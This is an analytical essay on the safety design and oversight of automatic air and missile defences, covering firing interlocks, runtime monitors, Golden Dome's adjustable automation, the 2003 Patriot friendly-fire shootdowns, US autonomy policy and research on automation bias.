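A counter can block the launcher after two shots, and a timer can disarm it after ten minutes. Each stays in effect until a person resets it. The counter limits the damage from a repeating error, but if six missiles arrive together, it leaves four unopposed.

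How much the timer helps depends on whether the crew has warning of an attack. With an error rate of one in a million, a system watching all American air traffic would fire wrongly 16 times a year if it were armed all year, but only once in 54 years if its crew armed it for ten hours a year. If attacks came without warning, however, the chance that the system was armed for one would be 10 in 8,760, or 0.1 per cent. A time limit improves the share of alarms that are real only if the crew can tell when an attack is likely.

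**Abort in flight.** An operator may be able to stop guiding a missile or order it to destroy itself. The *Gettysburg* incident, in which the captain decided to fire, shows how little time there is to do this. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired at two American jets within about a minute and had also targeted a third. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes, by which time both missiles had finished their flights.

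Eyer writes that someone announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser as one of the causes.

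The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, and it is unclear whether an abort contributed to the miss. The Washington Times (2025) says the missile deactivated before impact, and Fox News reported soon after the incident that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out as they tried to outrun it. Limiting the ship to one shot until someone had checked the result would have spared the crew the second missile, but it would have been dangerous for a ship whose group had come under drone and missile attack that night.

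### The arithmetic of combined checks

Combining interlocks can make wrongful engagements much rarer. Suppose that each of two checks wrongly passes one innocent flight in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both pass the same flight once in a million. But one fault may defeat both checks because they share data, power, code or assumptions. This is a common-cause failure. If p is the chance that a single check errs and β is the share of its errors that have a common cause, then:

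chance that both err = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. Their sum is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high as one in a million. For all American air traffic, the shared tenth of failures raises the number of wrongful engagements from 16 a year to about 1,600.

Checks also reject some real attacks. If three checks each pass 95 per cent of real attacks and their errors are independent, about 86 per cent (0.95³) will pass all three.

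| Condition for firing | Wrongful passes, unrelated errors | Wrongful passes, a tenth with a common cause | Real attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Both of two | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| All of three | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| Any two of three | 3 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

Three independent checks would keep the false-alarm rate within the 6 in a billion needed for half of all peacetime alarms to be real. But if a single cause can make all three fail, the third check adds almost no safety and still prevents the system from firing in more real attacks. The money for it would be better spent on giving the first two checks separate radars, power supplies and programmers.

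Requiring any two of three checks to agree is a common engineering compromise. Against six missiles, a system that needs all three checks to pass would allow shots at all six only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a system that needs any two. But some checks should be able to block a shot on their own. For example, if an aircraft gives a valid friendly reply, the system should not fire, even if two radars agree on the aircraft's position.

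Finding common causes of failure is harder than multiplying probabilities. The War Zone reports that on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, its data link had been failing, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Beyond these apparently separate problems, Eyer claims that aircraft positions from the data link, electronic warfare reports and IFF replies were all getting stuck in the same program. A designer could have counted these three sources as independent on paper.

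A single problem aboard the suspect aircraft can also make it fail several checks at once. If the crew were unconscious, the aircraft would fail separate checks on answering the radio, following a fighter's signals and turning away, even if every sensor and circuit worked perfectly.

### Runtime monitors

The software that tracks, classifies and ranks aircraft may be too complex for anyone to prove correct, especially if it contains a machine-learning classifier. A runtime monitor is a much simpler program placed between that software and the launcher. When the software proposes a shot, the monitor receives the target's reported speed and position, the age of the data, the IFF result, the number of shots already fired and the time left before the system disarms. It compares each with a limit and passes the firing command to the launcher only if all are acceptable.

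The monitor program can be short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that no combination of inputs makes it approve a shot outside the limits. The proof holds however the complex program behaves, as long as every firing command must go through the monitor. It is best to give the monitor its own processor and power supply, so that a crash in the main computer does not disable the monitor too.

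The proof does not establish that the monitor's inputs are accurate. It can guarantee that the monitor blocks every shot at a track with a reported speed below 400 metres per second, but not that the reported speed belongs to a real object. A monitor would have allowed a shot at the false track of 2003, because that track had a ballistic missile's speed, recent data and no friendly reply.

A monitor can catch some false data by checking whether its inputs agree. For example, a track that moves 300 metres in a second should not have a reported speed of 700 metres per second. A misaligned radar would pass this test, because it rotates every position by the same angle and leaves distances and speeds consistent. Detecting that error requires a second source, such as another radar or an aircraft whose position is already known.

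Designers must also decide when a monitor should allow firing again after blocking it. Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends withdrawing permission to fire as soon as the evidence deteriorates and restoring it slowly. If interference corrupted a track for 30 seconds and permission returned with the first clean reading, the system could switch rapidly between firing and holding fire while the data hovered around a threshold. Oktenli would restore permission only after good data had persisted, a second source had confirmed them or an operator had approved. Permission would also lapse if the track or the software changed before the shot.

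The fastest sea-skimming missile in these examples leaves 39 seconds, and a ten-second wait would use about a quarter of that. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a weapon used near civilians. An enemy could also jam the sensors continuously to keep the system from firing. Oktenli replies that firing on bad evidence does not defeat jamming, and that the system can go on tracking and passing on data. That is a good answer for a weapon that can wait, but tracking alone does not help a ship with a missile seconds away. The crew would have to fire without the automatic mode or accept the hit.

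American policy already contains part of this idea. According to Oktenli, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its time and area limits to break it off or get further input from an operator. The White House has ordered a review that may change the wording, with yearly reviews to follow. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should define software that selects targets as a weapon system itself. The directive's tests would then clearly cover this complex software as well as the missile it launches.

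### A last-resort system that works

Some American fighters already carry an automatic system that acts only in extreme cases. When a jet is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, rolls the jet upright and pulls it up. The system is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved a pilot who had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre.

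Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground, and says that it was introduced on the F-35 in 2019. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Their totals count rescues, so they do not show how often it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that test pilots were still checking fixes for problems found in service.

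The trigger is easier to define than one for shooting down an airliner, because it depends on the jet's motion and the height of the terrain. Suppose a jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5g). Gravity offsets about 1g, leaving about 4g, or 39 metres per second squared, to curve the jet's path. The jet then follows a circle with a radius of 250² ÷ 39, or about 1,600 metres, and loses about 215 metres of height before it levels out. Below that height, this pull-up comes too late. The computer needs the jet's position and speed and a map of the ground, but it does not have to interpret anyone's behaviour.

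Pilots can also usually recover from a mistake by Auto GCAS. If it pulls up needlessly, the pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps a shot at a target, but normally keeps the aircraft. When acting in error kills nobody, acting can be expected to save lives even if the chance of a crash is small. A needless pull-up could still be dangerous in close formation or in combat, and pilots who experienced many would have reason to turn the system off.

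Of all the uses of automatic fire, defence against anti-ship missiles comes closest to meeting these conditions, because most of the danger can be judged from the missile's flight and nobody is aboard. But an interceptor launched at a false track may hit a real aircraft, whereas a fighter that pulls up because of a faulty terrain map can resume its flight.

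## Which steps to automate and who switches automation on

Auto GCAS can act without permission because a needless pull-up rarely hurts anyone. Automating some steps in air defence is similarly low-risk, because a false alarm or an unnecessary fighter launch does little harm. But nobody can undo a hit on an airliner. Three main designs lie between a fully manual system and a fully automatic one.

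| Design | What happens without a human decision | What a person decides | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | The radar displays echoes | Everything else | Lost time |
| Automatic up to the shot | Detection, warning, launch of fighters or interceptor drones | Whether to fire | A needless flight or a needless trip to a shelter |
| Takeover of the controls | The aircraft turns away or lands itself | In some versions, when the takeover begins | A diverted flight, rarely a crash |
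| Automatic fire in a declared emergency | Everything, while the emergency lasts | Whether to declare the emergency | Deaths, but only during an emergency |
| Fully automatic | Everything, at all times | Nothing, unless someone vetoes a shot in time | Deaths, at any time |

### Automating everything except the shot

Automatic alarms could have recovered much of the time lost to slow reporting on 11 September 2001. The hijackers of American 77 switched off its transponder at 8:56, and an alarm at that moment would have given the military 41 minutes' notice instead of three. The first fighters that morning took off 15 minutes after the telephone call, so others could have taken off by about 9:11. Their pilots would still have needed someone to find the aircraft on radar.

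According to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), Israel's Home Front Command can sound a public alert seconds after a radar detection, without human involvement. The paper attributes this to rules that the Israelis wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches, and it recommends the same preparation for automatic weapons. The rehearsals are worth copying, but far fewer errors are tolerable when firing missiles than when sounding sirens.

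Launching an interceptor before anyone has decided to use it also gives the officer more time to decide. Suppose an attack drone flying at 50 metres per second appears on radar ten kilometres from a base. An interceptor drone that takes off at once and flies at 80 metres per second meets it after 77 seconds, about six kilometres out. The officer can use those 77 seconds to decide, and towards the end the interceptor's camera can show whether the target has a cockpit. The interceptor turns back unless the officer approves the attack, so this still counts as human approval. Launching early is less useful with a missile, because it cannot return and its wreckage will fall to the ground even if the officer calls off the attack.

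This design fails when nobody has the authority to give approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not tell what they were for, and no one there had the authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Faster detection would not have solved the problem at Langley and might not have solved it at Tower 22. The design also fails when several sea-skimming missiles arrive at once.

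### Taking over the aircraft's controls

A hijacked airliner need not be shot down if it cannot reach its target. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "Soft Walls" after the 2001 attacks. Each airliner would carry a map of forbidden zones and compare it with its position. As the aircraft approached a zone, the flight controls would push it away, gently at first, like a crosswind. The pilot could still steer, but close to the boundary could not turn the aircraft into the zone. Lee's design has no cockpit override, because a hijacker could use it, and no link to the ground.

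The distance at which the pushing must start depends on speed. An aircraft that flies straight at a wall needs at least one turning radius to avoid it:

turning radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan of the bank angle)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a bank of 30 degrees, the turning radius is 0.9 kilometres at a landing speed of 140 knots, 2.9 kilometres at 250 knots and 9.5 kilometres at 450 knots. The Pentagon is about two kilometres from the end of Reagan National's main runway. Soft Walls could therefore let a slow airliner land at Reagan National, but it would have to start turning a fast one well before the airport.

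This idea is attractive because nobody has to judge intent. The trigger is a boundary on a map, which applies equally to a hijacker, a lost pilot and an unconscious crew. But it protects places, not the people on board. The ground worker who stole a turboprop from Seattle's airport could still have crashed outside the zone.

In 2006, Boeing patented a more drastic version, often called the uninterruptible autopilot. Once it is switched on, the cockpit controls stop working, and the aircraft flies itself to an airport and lands. The patent describes several ways to start it, including a button for the crew, a sensor that detects force on the cockpit door and a signal from the ground. The system draws power from a source that people on board cannot reach. Boeing has not announced any airliner that carries it.

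Garmin's Autoland, a related system already used in smaller aircraft, picks an airport and lands the plane there if a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. In December 2025 it landed a King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they let it continue. Such a system might have saved the Helios airliner.

Pilots object that a takeover removes their authority when they most need it. American regulations give the captain the final say over the aircraft and allow any rule to be broken in an emergency. Lee replies that no emergency justifies landing on a city street. Yet in January 2009 the crew of a US Airways Airbus that had lost power in both engines glided down beside Manhattan and landed on the Hudson River, saving everyone aboard. A wall drawn too widely around Manhattan could have turned them away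 from the river, and without engine power they would have lost height in the turn.

A further objection to a version with a ground link is that someone outside the aircraft could use the link to seize it. Soft Walls has no such link, but it depends on data about the aircraft's position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the aircraft can fall back on inertial sensors, whose position estimates typically drift by about two kilometres an hour.

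The difficulty for regulators is proving that the equipment poses less risk than it removes. Their usual target is a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour of a failure that would destroy an airliner. If all 16.2 million flights that the FAA handles each year carried a system that just met this target, and the average flight lasted two hours, the system would cause a crash about every 31 years. Older aircraft would also cost more to equip. The Boeing 757s and 767s of 2001 lacked full electronic flight controls, so engineers would have had to fit new machinery to move their control surfaces.

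Counting lives strongly favours takeover over destruction. Let q be the chance that a needless takeover ends in a crash that kills the n people aboard, and assume the same risk in a real attack. Taking over then costs q × n expected lives, compared with P × (n + g) for doing nothing, where P is the chance that the aircraft is attacking and g the number of people at risk on the ground. Takeover costs fewer lives when:

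P > q × n ÷ (n + g)

With 150 people aboard, 3,000 on the ground and q at one in 1,000, the threshold is one in 21,000, compared with 4.8 per cent for a missile. A system that wrongly took over one flight in a million would do so 16 times a year and cause a fatal crash about once in 62 years. The figure for q is a guess, and the calculation leaves out sabotage. Takeover works only on aircraft that carry the equipment, which excludes missiles, drones and most light aircraft.

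### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

The third design keeps automatic fire off until someone declares an emergency. The most prominent plan of this kind is Golden Dome, a shield of sensors and interceptors meant to protect the United States from missiles and other air attacks. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described its command system at an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

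The case for automation is strongest for interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in space can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. In a large attack, hundreds of missiles might rise at once. A computer would have to assign interceptors to them within seconds, and Gopalaswamy and Dant think a human would not have time to decide on each shot. They support the programme and write from the standpoint of the industry that hopes to build it, but they object that Guetlein described "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then accepts, and which it rejects.

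If the software decides when to switch automation on, the human role in peacetime offers little protection. The threat level becomes one more condition in the trigger rule, and a burst of false tracks could satisfy the whole rule. If a person decides, a switch is still better than a slider, because it requires someone to decide at a recorded moment to let the machine fire. A commander who moves a slider a little at a time may never face that decision clearly.

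The other difficulty is surprise. Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. A decapitation attack is a strike on a country's leaders. Because it works best without warning, it would begin in peacetime, with the system fully under human approval, and its first victims might be the people authorised to switch automation on.

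The military has shown more public progress in testing the links between sensors and weapons than in deciding who has authority over them. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large Golden Dome tests checked software and these links. One took place in June at White Sands, New Mexico. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no contract award for the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon, or for a model for rehearsing that rule.

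Missiles have hit warships whose automatic defences were not fully switched on. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. In July 2006 a missile fired from Lebanon hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* and killed four sailors. The crew had not activated the ship's automatic defences because they did not expect such a weapon.

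Both ships suffered a sudden attack, the case Premise 1 relies on most. Automation that someone must switch on works better against an attack by overwhelming numbers of missiles, because the first ones give warning of the rest. Against a single missile that arrives without warning, it helps only if someone has already switched it on.

### Patriot's unused automatic mode

The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has that mode.

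This is good evidence that the most experienced user found automatic fire too dangerous for general use. It is a weaker safeguard than deleting the function, because an order can reverse it faster than engineers could restore deleted software. The Army reversed itself once before, when Iraq fired Scuds in 1991.

One reason to keep the automatic mode is that a battery without it would let some missiles through if a raid brought more than the crew could approve one by one. But crews who never practise with the mode would first use it during a heavy attack. It would be safer to train crews on the mode and keep it locked until a higher headquarters releases it than to leave it unlocked and order crews not to use it.

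The Army's decision also applies only to the Army. The Congressional Research Service lists 19 foreign governments that have acquired Patriot or appear in notices of proposed sales, and each makes its own rules. In the United States, Patriot is reportedly a candidate for the first version of Golden Dome. Defense Daily suggests that this version could be little more than existing defences plus Patriot and other batteries, with extra protection for the Washington area. If so, Patriot batteries with a dormant automatic mode could be placed near Reagan National Airport, in a system whose commander plans to automate more as threats grow.

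### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgment before the weapon is switched on. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him.

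Supervised defences against sudden or saturating attacks are exempt from senior review only for "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. A missile clearly qualifies, but it is unclear from the wording whether an airliner does, since it is equipment with people inside.

The Department of Defense widened the exemption between its 2012 and 2023 texts. The 2012 text covered manned bases and the onboard defence of manned vehicles and ships. The 2023 text, as DefenseScoop summarised it, adds networked defence of crewed platforms and the protection of deployed drones and robotic vehicles. A ship's own gun already qualified in 2012, but the 2023 text can also exempt a network of several ships' weapons or a system that guards equipment with nobody near it.

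The 2023 text may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the review on 5 June, with a deadline of 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording after 3 September should check whether a new version has replaced it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warns that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

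The memorandum partly answers who may switch automation on or off. It keeps commanders accountable and says that no company may be able to disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore cannot keep a secret off-switch, even as a safeguard. The memorandum also calls for respect for the chain of command but does not specify which rank may activate automatic fire.

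Other documents add to the pressure to automate. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, according to NDTV. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

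Some members of Congress want firmer limits. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask what would offset the risks if the new directive shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. He also asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The annual defence bill would put parts of the directive into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. But the bill does not spell out what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

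### The UN conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the latest attempt to start negotiating one failed. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, met in Geneva for a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

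The mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Any of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

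Even a strong treaty might leave automatic missile defence legal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the rest by kind of target, duration and area of use, and the presence of civilians, and requiring that a human be able to switch them off. A close-in gun on a warship could meet these conditions, but a battery beside a busy airport would have difficulty doing so.

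### What a sound switch needs

Current rules leave most of the details to commanders. At a minimum, a switch that limits automatic fire to emergencies must be off by default, a named authority must control it, the airspace must be cleared before it is turned on, it must expire after a set time, and its use must be recorded.

The authority to switch automation on should belong to a particular post, with named successors in case an attack kills or isolates the holder. How senior the post should be depends on the weapon. A ship's captain has to be able to activate a close-in gun, because a missile may leave no time to call anyone. For a land battery near civil traffic, a regional air commander should decide, since a crew under fire has a strong incentive to switch to automatic and cannot see the wider air situation. Placing the authority higher still would recreate the delay of 11 September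 2001, when Vice-President Cheney's permission to shoot reached the air defenders 28 minutes after United 93 had crashed.

An expiry time on automatic mode stops an emergency setting from becoming the normal one. Suppose a wartime base handles 20 friendly flights an hour and the system misjudges one in 1,000. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.02 for an hour in automatic mode, but 0.48 if the crew forgets to switch back for a whole day. The period should be short enough that the crew has to check the evidence again before renewing it, and the system should warn them before it lapses. If it lapsed during a raid, the battery would return to semi-automatic mode and the crew could still fire.

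Clearing the airspace first would have saved the people on Ukraine International Flight 752, because Iran had kept Tehran's airport open while its air defences were on alert for an American attack. At Grozny, the message that Russia was clearing the airspace came too late for Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. The order to clear the airspace has to come before the weapons are authorised to fire, and someone has to confirm that civilian aircraft have left.

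Clearing the airspace takes longer than a hijacking allows. When the FAA ordered every aircraft over the United States to land on 11 September, about 4,500 were in the air, and the sky was not clear until after noon, more than two hours later. Even a single airliner at the centre of Washington's restricted zone would need about as long to leave it as a hijacked one would need to fly in. During the clearance, innocent aircraft also turn off their planned routes all at once, so a rule that treats a change of course as suspicious would be least reliable then. Requiring cleared airspace is realistic in a missile war with some warning, but it rules out switching on automatic fire in response to a hijacked airliner.

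Automatic mode should default to off after a restart, a software update or a lost connection to the authority that approved its use. The 2012 directive similarly bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail. However, a broken link could leave a battery without automatic mode when it needs it. Giving a local commander pre-approved authority to switch it on in that case reduces the risk, as long as the authority expires after a short time.

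The record should show who switched automatic fire on and when, the stated reason, and every track on the screen at the time. It should also cover refusals, so that investigators can compare them with approvals. Under a recent American memorandum on counter-drone systems, officials who deny a request to employ such a system must document their reasons and send them to a central task force, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, which describes no matching duty for those who approve one. The memorandum governs the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it, but the same arrangement for automatic fire would make it easier for officials to approve switching it on than to refuse.

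The system should store the record automatically and send a copy outside the unit. The Danish army had to use a video and a telephone call to work out when its soldiers fired at Borris.

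## Human approval and veto

Whether the operator must approve each shot or can only veto it, the system stays limited to extreme cases only if the operator recognises the computer's mistakes and acts on them in time. American Patriot crews failed to do this twice in two weeks in 2003.

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

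The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The computer had classified the track by its flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

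The battery had sent an encrypted IFF query. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF set had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. If the power had failed, the Tornado might not have answered a query in that code either.

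The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had little information to check the symbol on their screen against. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them identify the jet as friendly. The jet would probably also have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

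US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, two men died even though the human check worked as the Army had designed it.

Published accounts differ on whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but does not specify the mode. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously" because it lacked links to headquarters. FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it fired by itself. Hawley writes that a later order allowed Patriot to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that at least some units were already using it. The British account suggests that a person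 decided to fire at the Tornado, but does not settle the question.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a second look before the system fired. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track on Patriot's displays. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," to prepare for a possible shot. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for a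 ballistic missile but found White's jet, and the interceptor killed him.

The new control failed because it added a condition for firing without requiring a separate decision to fire. Making a launcher ready is ordinarily a preparation, but in automatic mode it also removed the last interlock, so the director approved a shot without meaning to. It would have been safer to switch the batteries to semi-automatic mode, or to have a separate command used only to approve a shot. The standby order also gave no one new information, so anyone who checked the display again would still have seen a false track.

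NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official summary's findings that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. In Hawley's account, by contrast, the computer showed a missile where there was none, and the launch crew may never have known that they had fired at an aircraft. The difference matters for prevention, because better recognition of friendly jets does not remove a track created by interference.

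An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had taught them.

Other crews had already seen false tracks. The reporter Robert Riggs was in a command post where operators were staring at apparent missiles when a representative of the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting, "Don't shoot!" Riggs's account appears in an article from The Register, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

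The Air Force then required the batteries to get its specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

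*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how automation turns an operator into a supervisor. Supervisors tend to lose track of what is in the air, what it means and what will happen next, and their own skills fade from lack of use. The paper includes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which approval is level five and veto is level six. The work is much the same at both levels, because the person mostly watches a machine that is usually right.

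The Army's training made this worse. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying tracks, but that the findings did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had encouraged commanders to trust it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in following other air traffic "have atrophied". In Iraq, friendly objects outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1.

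Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

Hawley offers two explanations, and misplaced trust fits the events of 2003 better than dulled attention. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track and acted within a minute, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case was giving orders. More alert people with the same training and display would probably have done the same. Long monitoring is a greater danger to a veto during a quiet watch, when the computer may start an engagement that nobody expects.

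Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had an interest in being proved right, but he did not invent the explanation after the event. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, and it called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Hawley's 2007 report quotes the board's recommendation to train crews on confusing scenarios, with surprises they haven't been briefed on.

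Hawley does not want people to approve every shot. He thinks operators who trust the system too little could hold it back during a mass missile attack and let missiles through. He wants users to accept that the system makes mistakes, crews to train on hard cases, and developers to leave room to redesign a system after testing it with operators. The Army has changed its procedures and now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient, and similar errors recurred in tests when events departed from the script.

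### Experiments on following a computer's advice

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a computer's advice despite good reason to take it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice at random from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice could be right or wrong, and the adviser was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

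The experimenters also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent as scores rose, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject.

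The other effects were modest. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. After AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched over 25 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind the first two figures explains only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching. A switch was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

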